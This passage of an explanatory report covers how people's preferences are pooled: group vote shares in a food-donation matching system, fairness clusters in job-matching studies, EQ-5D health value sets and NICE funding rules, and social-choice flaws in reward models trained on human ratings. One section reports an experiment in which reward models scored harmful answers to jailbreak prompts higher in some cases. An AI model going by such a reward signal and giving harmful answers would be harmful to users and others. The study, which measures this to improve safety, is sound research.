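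The proof assumes that errors are random and equally common for everyone. Partial pooling breaks this assumption because it moves a dissenter's model towards the majority, and errors in the same direction don't cancel out. A minority also loses influence if its models are less accurate than other people's. A model that ranks at random gives every option the same number of points on average, so its owner's preferences don't affect the result.

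Unequal voting shares also make errors cancel less well. Three staff models hold 46 percent of the votes, so independent errors cancel only about as well as they would among 12 equal voters, rather than 23.

### Whom the group shares protect

A fixed share protects a small group from being swamped. Donors would keep their 11 votes even if a thousand more volunteers joined.

But a group's influence over decisions can differ from its share of the votes. If there are two options and each of the four groups votes as a bloc, the staff need only one other group to win, while the other three groups can beat the staff only by combining their 54 votes. Donors with 11 votes can therefore change the result in as many situations as recipients with 24. With many options, the size of a group's share matters more because every vote adds to an organisation's Borda score.

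The shares also depend on who sets them. The 15 participants who proposed shares included staff, and the average of their proposals gave staff 46 percent of the votes, although staff accounted for only 13 percent of the models. Staff put much more weight on travel time and the date of the last donation than the other groups did. Here the shares strengthened a minority view, but one held by the people who already made the decisions.

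The people who eat the food had no vote. The charity had no contact details for them, and Lee and colleagues believed these people knew too little about the delivery process to weigh its effects on everyone involved. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them, though the researchers planned to include them directly later.

Giving each group a share of the vote does little for minorities within the group. Some volunteers cared mainly about travel time, while others weighed it equally with the recipients' needs. A volunteer who disagrees with the other five has 3.2 votes, compared with 15.3 for a lone dissenter among the staff. The dispatcher's screen shows only each group's average ranking. If three volunteers rank an organisation 1st and three rank it 99th, it appears as 50th, the same as if all six had ranked it 50th.

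Giving each group a share of the votes does not help a view that is spread evenly across the groups. Participants disagreed, for example, about whether to favour large or small organisations. If a third of the models in every group favoured small ones, those models would have a third of the votes whatever share each group had.

With only 23 models, participants might also try to influence the result by answering strategically. Lee and colleagues consider this virtually impossible, because the same model votes on many unpredictable donations. Their argument is weaker for recipient organisations, whose size and local poverty rate change little between donations. A representative could benefit by exaggerating the importance of whichever attribute favours their organisation, though each recipient's small share of the votes limits the gain.

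### Fairness and performance in job matching

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, grouped people by their weights instead of their roles. In December 2022 they recruited 1,100 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 837 after excluding people who, for example, failed attention checks. Each person made 20 choices between pairs of imaginary AI systems that predicted which job applicants an employer would hire.

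For each choice, participants saw ten applicants with their race (Black or White), their expertise (high or low), the employer's actual decision and both systems' predictions. The predictions differed for only two applicants. The researchers fitted seven weights to each person's answers. Four concerned performance, and the other three concerned fairness:

- racial balance: the share of Black applicants whom the system expects the employer to hire, divided by the same share for White applicants
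- equal opportunity: the same ratio among applicants whom the employer did hire
- expertise: the share of all applicants who are highly skilled and whom the system expects the employer to hire.

A clustering algorithm then put people with similar weights into five groups:

| Cluster | People | Weights on the fairness measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | no clear preference |
| B | 368 | no clear preference |
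| C | 41 | for equal opportunity and expertise, against racial balance |
| D | 29 | against equal opportunity and expertise |
| E | 22 | for racial balance, against equal opportunity |

Clusters A and B contain 89 percent of participants, and their weights differed clearly from zero only on the performance measures. Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging could therefore marginalise the minorities who care about fairness. But these minorities want different things, so if designers gave them a joint share of the vote, clusters C and E would oppose each other on racial balance.

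The study may also underestimate how many people care about fairness. A racial balance ratio of 1 is perfectly fair, but the model assumes that a person always prefers either a higher or a lower ratio. Someone who dislikes both 0.5 and 1.5 could have a fitted weight near zero and look indifferent. The estimates are also noisy, because each person gave only 20 answers and changing one prediction can affect several of the seven measures.

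The sample represents the public poorly. Two thirds of the participants were men, 89 percent were White, and 94.8 percent said they had developed a machine-learning model.

Demographic shares would not reliably protect the small clusters. Cluster D was 21 percent non-White, compared with 11 percent of the sample, but that is only six people, and most of the cluster was White. Gender and political affiliation were not notably associated with any cluster.

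The small clusters could still have considerable influence in a vote by models, because clusters A and B had opposite priorities on performance. One cluster favoured precision (being right about the applicants the system expects the employer to hire) and the other favoured specificity (correctly identifying those the employer rejects). If all of A opposed all of B, the vote would be 377 to 368, and the 92 people in the small clusters would decide the result.

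## National weights for health states

Health services were using the public's preferences long before the projects described so far. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises which treatments the National Health Service in England should fund. To compare them, it uses a health questionnaire called the EQ-5D and a set of weights, known as a value set, that turns a patient's answers into a single number. For more than two decades those weights came from interviews with about 3,000 members of the British public in the early 1990s.

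### Five dimensions of health

The EQ-5D covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, patients choose one of five levels for each, from no problems (1) to extreme problems (5). A five-digit code records the answers. For example, 11143 means severe pain, moderate anxiety or depression, and no other problems. The five levels allow 3,125 possible states, compared with 243 in the older three-level version.

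The value set, not the code, shows how bad a state is, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. A negative value means the public considers a state worse than being dead.

### Trading years of life

Researchers usually obtain these values with a method called time trade-off. They ask a respondent to compare ten years in some health state with a shorter life in full health, and vary its length until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, the state's value is 7/10, or 0.7.

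Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state. For them, researchers add ten years of full health before the ten years in the bad state, and again ask how many years of full health alone would be equally good. A respondent who answers six would give up four of the added years to avoid the bad state, so its value is (6 − 10)/10, or −0.4. The lowest value she can give is −1, because she cannot give up more than the ten added years.

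Unlike a pairwise choice, time trade-off measures how much people mind a health state, in years of healthy life. But some people may value a healthy year more than others do. Parents of young children, for example, might refuse to give up any years of life to avoid pain, however severe.

Some studies also ask people to choose between two health states, a method health economists call a discrete choice experiment. These choices show how the dimensions compare, but researchers need the time trade-off answers to place death on the scale.

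Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, combined both methods to produce a value set for England. Each of 996 people completed ten time trade-off tasks and seven discrete choice tasks. Nobody could value all 3,125 states, so the researchers assumed that each problem lowers a state's value by a fixed amount, and estimated 20 such amounts:

| Dimension | Slight | Moderate | Severe | Extreme |
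|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.058 | 0.076 | 0.207 | 0.274 |
| Self-care | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.164 | 0.203 |
| Usual activities | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.162 | 0.184 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.063 | 0.084 | 0.276 | 0.335 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.078 | 0.104 | 0.285 | 0.289 |

The value of 11143 is therefore 1 − 0.276 − 0.104 = 0.62. The worst state, 55555, has a value of −0.285.

### From values to funding

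A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by the value of the person's health. Five years in state 11143 are worth 5 × 0.62 = 3.1 QALYs. A treatment that restored full health for those five years would add 1.9 QALYs. If it cost £50,000 more than existing care, each additional QALY would cost about £26,300.

NICE compares this figure with a threshold, which the government raised in 2026 to a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. For severe conditions, its committees can multiply the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how much future health the patients stand to lose. They can then accept some treatments that they would otherwise reject.

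### The new UK value set

An independent review raised concerns about the data and statistical model behind the England value set, so NICE never adopted it. NICE asked for a new study with stricter checks, and in February 2025 it made updating the value set a priority (NICE, 2025).

*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 1,200 adults from all four UK nations. The researchers used time trade-off to value 102 health states and dropped any answers that participants said they would reconsider. Their statistical model accounts for some people giving consistently lower values than others, and recognises that a value of −1 may stand for something worse. But the published value set describes only the average respondent.

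NICE consulted on the change in April 2026 and adopted the new set on 27 August. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) scored the same 2017 survey answers in several ways. The average was 0.891 with the new weights and 0.833 when the answers were converted to the old scale. The change affects some patients much more than others. If a year in imperfect health has a higher value, extending a patient's life by a year adds more QALYs, while curing the illness adds fewer.

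NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) includes an analysis of 39 past funding decisions:

| Type of medicine | Decisions | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer medicines | 17 | −12.0% |
| Other medicines that extend life | 11 | −8.8% |
| Other medicines that do not extend life | 11 | +58.8% |

NICE cautions that the last figure comes from a small sample, and expects little effect on access because a modest price cut could often offset it. But it lists people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis among those who could lose out. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that the drug industry's trade association examined 71 appraisals and concluded that patients could lose access to some medicines. The association's members have a financial interest in the outcome, but NICE also says some patients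 could lose out.

These patients may lose out even if the public cares about their conditions as much as before. According to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, by the health economics research organisation OHE, anxiety, depression and usual activities now count for relatively more than in the 1990s, and mobility and self-care count for less. OHE adds that the new questionnaire and interview method may explain part of the change.

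### One average for each country

Researchers handle cultural differences in health valuation by giving each country its own value set. The table compares the England set with the Dutch set (Versteegh and colleagues, 2016) and the Japanese set (Shiroiwa and colleagues, 2016).

| Health state | England | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to walk about, no other problems | 0.726 | 0.750 | 0.696 |
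| Extreme anxiety or depression, no other problems | 0.711 | 0.532 | 0.743 |
| Worst level on every dimension | −0.285 | −0.446 | −0.025 |

With the Dutch weights, curing extreme anxiety or depression adds 0.468 QALYs a year, nearly twice as much as restoring the ability to walk (0.250). With the Japanese weights, restoring the ability to walk adds more (0.304 against 0.257). Two health services with the same budget and the same available treatments could therefore fund different ones.

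It is hard to know how much of this variation reflects culture. The worst state has a value of −0.285 in the England set and −0.567 in the new UK set, although most of the UK's population lives in England. The two research teams used different tasks and statistical models, and so did teams in other countries. Translating the levels adds uncertainty, since "severe" may sound worse in one language than another.

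A separate set of values for each country, like the Moral Machine's national averages, leaves disagreements within the country unresolved. Schneider (2021), in *Social tariffs and democratic choice*, asks why the country should be the unit. He questions using UK-wide values for decisions about England, and suggests that local authorities might use local values for local programmes. He accepts that this would be worth the cost only if communities' values differed enough to change decisions.

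### The public or the patients

Most respondents in valuation studies have to imagine the health states they rate, and people who live with a condition often rate it higher. In 1978, Sackett and Torrance found that the public gave life on dialysis a value of 0.39, while dialysis patients gave it 0.56.

Part of the gap comes from adaptation. People with a long-term illness or disability learn new skills, change their plans and find other things to enjoy. Someone imagining the condition tends to think about the loss and forget how much of life would stay the same.

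Using patients' values does not always favour patients, as the dialysis figures show:

| Benefit over ten years | QALYs with the public's value | QALYs with patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Staying alive on dialysis | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Full health instead of dialysis | 6.1 | 4.4 |

Patients' higher value makes it more worthwhile to keep them alive, but less worthwhile to cure them.

Supporters of public values argue that taxpayers fund the health service and that anyone might become ill. On this view, the value set works like the terms of an insurance policy, which people should agree on before they know what they will need. Supporters also worry about adaptation. A patient may report a good life because she has learned to expect little, and they think a health service should not take that as a reason to withhold treatment.

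Supporters of patients' values reply that the public has to guess what a condition is like, and often guesses wrong. Sweden's agency for pharmaceutical benefits prefers values from people who have the condition. Both sides have a point, because patients who adapt can either regain well-being or lower their expectations, and a single number doesn't distinguish between the two.

Using public values also weakens a justification economists often give for adding up QALYs, that the total measures how much better off people are. Schneider points out that NICE's totals do not measure this, because they value a change in someone's health by society's average preferences instead of that person's own. He finds it more plausible to treat the value set as a collective decision about what health is worth, which therefore needs a democratic justification.

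People's answers also depend on the question they are asked. In valuation studies, they consider their own health. According to OHE, when researchers ask people as citizens how a health service should spend its money at the end of life, many prioritise improving quality of life over extending it. The new value set, however, tends to favour treatments that extend life.

### The disability-rights objection

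Disability-rights advocates object to the calculation itself. Suppose a treatment costs £20,000 for each additional year of life. For patients who would otherwise be in full health, that is £20,000 per QALY, which is below NICE's threshold. For patients with a lifelong disability that the public values at 0.5, it is £40,000 per QALY, which is above the threshold. Both groups gain the same number of years, but the second is at a disadvantage because it already has a disability. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy.

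Negative values make the problem worse. Saving the life of someone in a state worth −0.2 would reduce the total number of QALYs. Schneider (2020) argues that such calculations discriminate against people with severe conditions, and that every life should have a value of at least zero. In the 2017 survey analysed by Cheng and colleagues, 1.2 percent of adults in England were in states with negative values under the new UK weights. The survey did not cover people in care homes.

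Economists who defend QALYs answer that the measure has to count improvements in health. If a year with a disability had a value of 1, a treatment that removed the disability without extending life would add no QALYs. One alternative is to use the weights for improvements in quality of life but count every additional year of life as a full year. Decisions would then no longer follow from a single scale, and a short extension of life in very poor health could take priority over a large improvement in someone else's quality of life.

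Some survey respondents may share the advocates' view that a year of life is equally valuable in any state of health, which would lead them to give every state the same value. The England set excludes 84 people whose time trade-off answers the researchers considered implausible, including 23 who gave the same value to all ten states. Some of the 23 may have misunderstood the task, but Schneider argues that researchers should not automatically remove such answers, since they may follow from sincere beliefs. Keeping these 23 people would hardly have changed the weights. If they had all valued every state at 1, a mean of 0.20 would have risen to about 0.22.

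### Oregon's priority list

In 1989 Oregon decided to extend Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, to everyone in the state below the poverty line. To pay for this, the state planned to stop covering low-priority treatments. To rank treatments, a commission used a telephone survey in which 1,001 residents rated how bad various symptoms and limitations were. The survey used a different questionnaire from the EQ-5D but took much the same approach.

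The first list, published in 1990, ranked about 1,600 combinations of a condition and a treatment by cost per unit of benefit. It placed splints for a painful jaw joint just above surgery for appendicitis, which many people found absurd. David Eddy, a physician who analysed the list, showed how this happened. Splints cost $98.51 and improved a patient's quality of life by 0.16 for five years, while removing an infected appendix cost $5,744 and gained 0.97 a year for 48 years. Both came to about $123 per QALY. For the price of one appendix operation, the state could treat 58 people with jaw pain and produce about the same number of QALYs, but the patient with appendicitis could die without the operation.

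The commission gave up this method. It sorted 709 combinations into 17 broad categories, with treatments for fatal conditions near the top, and moved some items by hand. It still used the survey ratings to judge how much good a treatment did. The legislature agreed to fund the first 587 items.

Oregon needed the federal government's permission to change Medicaid in this way. In August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused it because the plan appeared to violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. His department argued that the survey ratings partly reflected stereotypes, because they were based on the assumption that life with a disability was worth less than life without one. It also objected that the plan gave liver transplants a lower priority for patients whose liver disease was caused by alcoholism.

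Oregon removed the survey ratings. For its next list, it considered whether a treatment prevented death and whether it left patients free of symptoms. The department also objected to the second criterion, because some people with disabilities can never be free of symptoms. The federal government approved a further revision in March 1993, and the programme began in February 1994.

This protected people with disabilities from the majority's beliefs about their lives, but it also removed information that some of them might have wanted counted. A ranking based mainly on survival gives little weight to relieving pain or helping someone walk. American law still favours this kind of protection. Since 2010, it has barred Medicare, the federal programme for older people and some people with disabilities, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

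### Mean, median and majority

Nearly all national value sets estimate the mean of people's values. Devlin (2017) contrasts this with the median, the value held by the person in the middle. She argues that evidence cannot settle which one a health service should use, because the choice is ethical.

Schneider shows how much depends on whether the mean or the median is used. In the British study from the 1990s, 735 people valued the state of having extreme pain and no other problems. The median was 0.43, but some people gave the state a strongly negative value, which pulled the mean down to 0.24. Fifty-eight percent of respondents would have preferred a value higher than the mean. A treatment that costs £10,000 a year and keeps people alive in this state would fail NICE's test if the mean is used, at about £41,700 per QALY, but pass if the median is used, at about £23,300.

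Schneider objects that the mean gives more influence to people with extreme views, which conflicts with the principle of one person, one vote. The median doesn't have this problem, and if everyone prefers numbers closer to their own value, no other number can beat it in a majority vote.

But a minority's views can have no effect on the median, as with weights for driverless cars. If 70 percent of people value a state at 0.5 and 30 percent at −0.5, the median is 0.5 and the mean is 0.2. If the 30 percent lowered their value to −1, the mean would fall to 0.05 and the median would stay at 0.5. Supporters of the mean can therefore say that it reflects how much a minority fears a state.

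The median has another weakness, which Schneider illustrates with three people and two health states:

| Person | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.65 | 0.44 | state 1 |
| Second | 0.94 | 0.83 | state 1 |
| Third | 0.34 | 0.98 | state 2 |
| Median | 0.65 | 0.83 | state 2 |

Two of the three people prefer state 1, but the medians favour state 2. The means also favour state 2, by 0.75 to 0.64, because the third person's preference is so strong. Both averages therefore fail a simple test described by Dolan (2003), that most people should regard moving to a higher-valued state as an improvement.

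An advantage of the mean is that the difference between two means equals the mean of everyone's differences, which is useful because funding decisions depend on changes in health. Medians don't have this property. The three people's median difference is 0.11 in favour of state 1, but the difference between the medians is 0.18 in favour of state 2.

Schneider's alternative is to decide on each health programme by majority vote, with each person's vote worked out from their own values. An analyst would calculate how many QALYs the programme produces according to each person's values, and count that person as voting in favour if the resulting cost per QALY is below the threshold.

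Suppose that a programme costs £15,000 per patient and the threshold is £30,000 per QALY, so it has to produce at least 0.5 QALYs per patient. If the gain is 0.4 QALYs according to the values of 60 percent of people and 0.9 according to those of the other 40 percent, the mean gain is 0.6, and NICE would approve the programme under its usual method, although it would lose a vote by 60 to 40.

Schneider doesn't expect health services to adopt this soon, because they would need detailed data on every programme and a full set of values for every voter. He also acknowledges that a small majority with little to gain could outvote a large minority with a lot to lose. The advantage is that everyone could see how many people's values supported a decision, which a national average doesn't show.

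### Keeping each person's weights

Such a vote would be impossible with conventional data, because each respondent values only about ten states. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *A new method for valuing health*, therefore asked people directly how important each dimension and level was to them. Schneider, van Hout and colleagues (2022), in *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool*, turned these interviews into an online survey and tried it with 50 people in the UK. It has three main parts:

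1. Respondents rate how bad each level of a problem is compared with the worst level.
2. They give points to the five dimensions, with 100 for the one that matters most to them.
3. They compare the worst health state with being dead, which fixes the scale.

Suppose someone gives 100 points to pain and 200 points in total to the other four dimensions. On a scale where full health is 1, she values the worst state at −0.2, a difference of 1.2. Extreme pain then lowers a state's value by 100/300 × 1.2 = 0.40. If she considers severe pain 70 percent as bad as extreme pain, it lowers the value by 0.28. The same calculation for the other dimensions gives her value for each of the 3,125 states.

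Researchers can average these personal value sets to get a national one, but they can also see how individuals differ from the average. In *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health*, Schneider applied the method to a larger sample of 874 people in the UK. Their personal value sets correctly predicted 78 percent of their answers to three further choices. People's values varied greatly, but demographic characteristics explained only a small part of the variation. Separate value sets for men and women, or for different age groups, would therefore still hide most of the disagreement.

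Averaging personal value sets can also give people unequal influence. Someone who values the worst state at −1 has 2 units to divide among the five dimensions, while someone who values it at 0 has 1. The first person's priorities therefore count twice as much in the average weights. Rescaling everyone's values to the same range would remove this difference but also discard people's views about how bad severe illness is compared with death.

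The method requires people to state their priorities in numbers, which may be harder than choosing between two lives. Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) wanted a more diverse sample for *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L*, so they had interviewers help respondents and offered the survey in English, Zulu, Tswana and Afrikaans. They planned for only 60 respondents, enough for a preliminary value set but too few to represent the country.

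Personal value sets could also help with decisions that affect only one patient. *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* proposes a clinical trial in which patients would work out their own values during a consultation and use them to compare treatments. A patient who minds pain much more than limited mobility could then choose the treatment that better relieves pain, even if most people would choose differently. A health service deciding whether to fund a treatment for everyone still has to combine people's values or choose between them.

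## Language models trained on pooled human ratings

Chatbot developers also have to combine people's values, because one trained model answers everybody. The most common method starts by having people compare two answers to the same question. Developers pool these ratings to train a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers during its training. A health economist can keep each respondent's personal value set and examine it later, but a reward model gives each answer only one score, however much the raters disagreed.

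### From ratings to training

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and has three steps:

1. Raters see two answers that a language model has written to the same prompt, and choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. It turns a prompt and an answer into a number, the reward.
3. Developers adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher rewards.

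The second step uses the Bradley-Terry model. Each choice adds a loss to the total, and the computer searches for the rewards that make the total as small as possible:

loss = ln(1 + e^−(reward of the chosen answer − reward of the rejected answer))

If the chosen answer has a reward of 2 and the rejected one a reward of 1, the loss is 0.31. If the rewards are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Minimising this loss gives the same result as maximum likelihood.

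Survey researchers list their attributes in advance, whereas a reward model learns its own features during training. The model can still score an answer with a weighted sum. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) describe a network that converts each answer into a list of features, which are then weighted and added up.

In the third step, developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the original language model. The size of the penalty depends on a setting, λ. The best compromise between the two goals is

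new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward / λ)

Suppose a language model initially gives two answers equally often, and 60 percent of raters prefer the first. The fitted rewards then differ by 0.41. If λ is 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60 percent of the time, matching the raters' split. If λ is 0.1, it gives the first answer 98 percent of the time. The parameter λ is meant to limit how much training changes the model, but it also affects how often the model gives the answer the minority prefers.

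Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this leads to the same result under their assumptions.

### Helpfulness and safety in one score

Raters may judge an answer's helpfulness or its safety, and the two can conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. An experiment in *Distributional Preference Learning* tested what happens when one reward model is trained on both kinds of judgment, using ratings published by the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the less harmful one.

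The researchers trained one reward model on each half of the ratings and a third model on all of them. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Ratings used for training | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
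| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Guessing would give 50 percent in the last column, so the model trained on harmlessness had learned nothing useful about helpfulness. The combined model scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases. The mix of the two kinds of ratings determined how often helpfulness outweighed safety, and nobody had chosen that rate.

A multi-attribute reward model makes the balance explicit:

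reward = (weight of helpfulness × helpfulness score) + (weight of safety × safety score)

Developers train each score only on ratings of the quality it measures. They can then set the weights themselves or learn them from raters' overall choices, as in the example of the car. In some designs, another network chooses the weights for each prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about poisons than in one about poetry.

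Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and a cautious answer scores 0.3 and 0.9. With equal weights, the cautious answer wins by 0.60 to 0.55, but it loses if helpfulness gets more than 54 percent of the weight. People who disagree with the outcome can at least see which number to dispute.

Separate scores require a record of which quality each rater was judging, and developers don't always have one. Separate scores also leave disagreement about each quality unresolved. If 30 percent of raters consider mockery of a religion harmful and 70 percent do not, the safety score pools their views before anyone applies a weight to it, so a higher weight on safety would not restore the minority's view of what is safe.

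### Whose ratings developers use

Published research often leaves out who the raters were. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. Of these papers, 91 percent did not identify any specific group whose values the system should follow. Only 29 gave the number of raters, usually below 100, though one project had 13,000. These figures are approximate, since the reviewers agreed only 64 percent of the time about whether a paper reported how many raters it had.

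The review covers research papers, which may differ from what companies now disclose about their products. It quotes OpenAI's 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which describes aligning the model to the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than to human values more broadly.

A small pool can miss a moral minority altogether. If 5 percent of the population hold a view, a random pool of 50 raters has an 8 percent chance of including nobody who holds it. The risk is greater if the company recruits raters from places or professions where the view is rare. Smart and colleagues also found a trend towards replacing human raters with language models, which saves money but makes it even harder to say whose values the ratings represent.

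### A hidden Borda count

Even when the pool includes a minority, the minority's influence depends on how the fitting method handles disagreement. A reward model's input includes the prompt and the answers but not who rated them. *Distributional Preference Learning* calls this kind of missing information hidden context. It proves the earlier result that pooling ranks answers by their Borda scores if ratings are unlimited, pairs are drawn evenly, and each answer's score can take any value independently of the others.

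Borda scores leave out how strongly each rater feels about an answer. The Borda ranking still matches the ranking by average utility if raters' hidden differences are random and follow the same distribution for every answer. But members of a moral minority differ from other raters in the same direction on particular answers, so their differences don't cancel out.

In the earlier example, 60 percent of people ranked three options X, Y, Z and 40 percent ranked them Y, Z, X. Suppose X, Y and Z are answers to a moral question. X presents the majority's view as fact, Y explains both views, and Z presents the minority's view as fact. Y gets the highest reward if raters compare each pair of answers equally often, but X gets it if they never see Z.

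So the minority gets a balanced answer only because raters also saw Z, which nobody ranked first. Even with Z included, X gets the highest reward again if raters compare X with Y more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. A company could change the result in this way without noticing.

Language models write many of the answers that raters compare, so if a model rarely writes an answer like Z, raters get few chances to reject it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that there are far more possible answers than candidates in an election, and that the model changes while developers are collecting ratings. So the set of options is never fixed the way a ballot is.

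The dependence on Z violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires a group's preference between two options to depend only on its members' preferences between those two (*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, 2024). The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can meet this condition for every set of individual rankings while also respecting unanimity and producing a consistent ranking. Any replacement for the Borda count would therefore have some other fault.

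Borda scoring also rewards dishonest ratings. If the 60 percent claimed to rank Y last, X would score 1.2, Z 1.0 and Y 0.8, so the majority would get its favourite. As with averaged weights, this tactic is more realistic for an organised group than for one rater among thousands.

### When the fit overrules everyone

When each answer's score can be set freely, a pooled fit never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers. But a reward model also has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it relies on features. This allows the failure mentioned earlier, in which a weighted sum contradicts a unanimous preference.

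Ge and colleagues' counterexample has three answers, a near-copy of each, and two groups of raters with opposite views of the original three. In the version below, 70 percent of raters like detail and friendliness equally, while the other 30 percent dislike detail and don't care about friendliness. The stars mark the near-copies, and the zero point of each feature is arbitrary.

| Answer | Detail | Friendliness | Score from the 70 percent | Score from the 30 percent | Fitted reward |
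|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.15 |
| A* | 1.99 | 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 | 1.15 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.59 |
| B* | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.58 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C* | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

Everybody prefers C* to C because it is a little shorter and friendlier, but the fitted weights give C* the lower reward. The raters split 70 to 30 on A against B, B against C and A against C, and the weights that best fit these splits space the three answers evenly. Scoring on detail alone produces this spacing, so detail gets a weight of about 0.56 and friendliness only 0.02. The comparison between C and C* barely affects the weights, because putting two almost identical answers in the wrong order adds very little to the loss.

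*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a budget. When raters disagree, the loss penalizes large differences in reward, because some raters prefer the other answer whichever one the reward favors. The weights therefore have to stay small, and common comparisons between very different answers have the most influence on how the fit allocates them.

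Ge and colleagues' published proof contains one incorrect value, but *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that it can be corrected and that the result stands. A more flexible reward formula does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can persist when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from certain small neural networks. They can guarantee unanimity for weighted sums in an idealised case where the differences between the compared answers are all the same size and point in every direction equally often. This suggests that choosing the comparisons more carefully could help.

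It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and large groups of raters rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One answer could then be worse than another on every principle and still get a higher reward.

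Ge and colleagues propose an alternative rule, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of answers, find the one that most raters prefer. An answer's Copeland score is the number of other answers it beats in this way.
2. Keep only the rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
3. Give first place to the answer with the highest Copeland score that can come first in one of these rankings. Fill second place in the same way, and continue to the end.

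In the example, this gives the ranking A, A*, B, B*, C*, C. The order of C and C* is now correct, but the ranking is exactly the majority's. Respecting majorities and unanimity does not protect a minority, so the 30 percent still lose every dispute, as they did under the pooled fit. For the answers X, Y and Z, the new rule would rank X first whether or not raters saw Z, provided that some set of weights can produce that ranking. The 40 percent would then lose the balanced answer that the Borda count gave them.

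Nasipuri and colleagues instead look for weights that violate as few unanimous and majority preferences as possible. On a set of real ratings, their method produced about 16 percent fewer violations than a standard linear fit. Since the count includes majority preferences, a lower number doesn't mean that minorities did better.

### How much welfare pooling can lose

The Borda count ignores how much people mind, so it can also choose answers that make people worse off on average. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by distortion:

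distortion = average utility of the best possible policy / average utility of the trained model

A policy here is a rule for how often to give each answer. A distortion of 2 means that users get half the benefit they could have had. The researchers look for the worst case over all populations, and make four main assumptions:

- Each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1.
- Each user answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model.
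- A single number, β, describes how closely everyone's choices follow their utilities.
- There are unlimited ratings, from separate users.

If each user rates only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
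| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 |

Like the earlier limit for the Borda count, this one rises as people answer more consistently.

The proof depends on a small minority that cares a great deal. Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible answers. For 20 percent of users, one special answer is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. For the other 80 percent, the special answer is worth nothing and each of the rest is worth 0.1. When raters compare the special answer with any other, they split almost exactly in half, because the minority nearly always chooses it and the majority often chooses it by mistake. They also split evenly on every other pair.

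No method can identify the special answer from these ratings. That answer has an average utility of 0.20, against 0.08 for the others, so users lose 60 percent of the possible benefit when a method picks a different one. Asking each user several questions could help, because it would show that the same people keep choosing the same answer.

Standard training can do worse than this limit. For large β, its distortion can be about twice as high, and it can grow exponentially with β when the language model has to stay close to its original version. Gölz and colleagues show why with three answers, which can be given these values:

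| Answer | Worth to 97 percent of users | Worth to 3 percent of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

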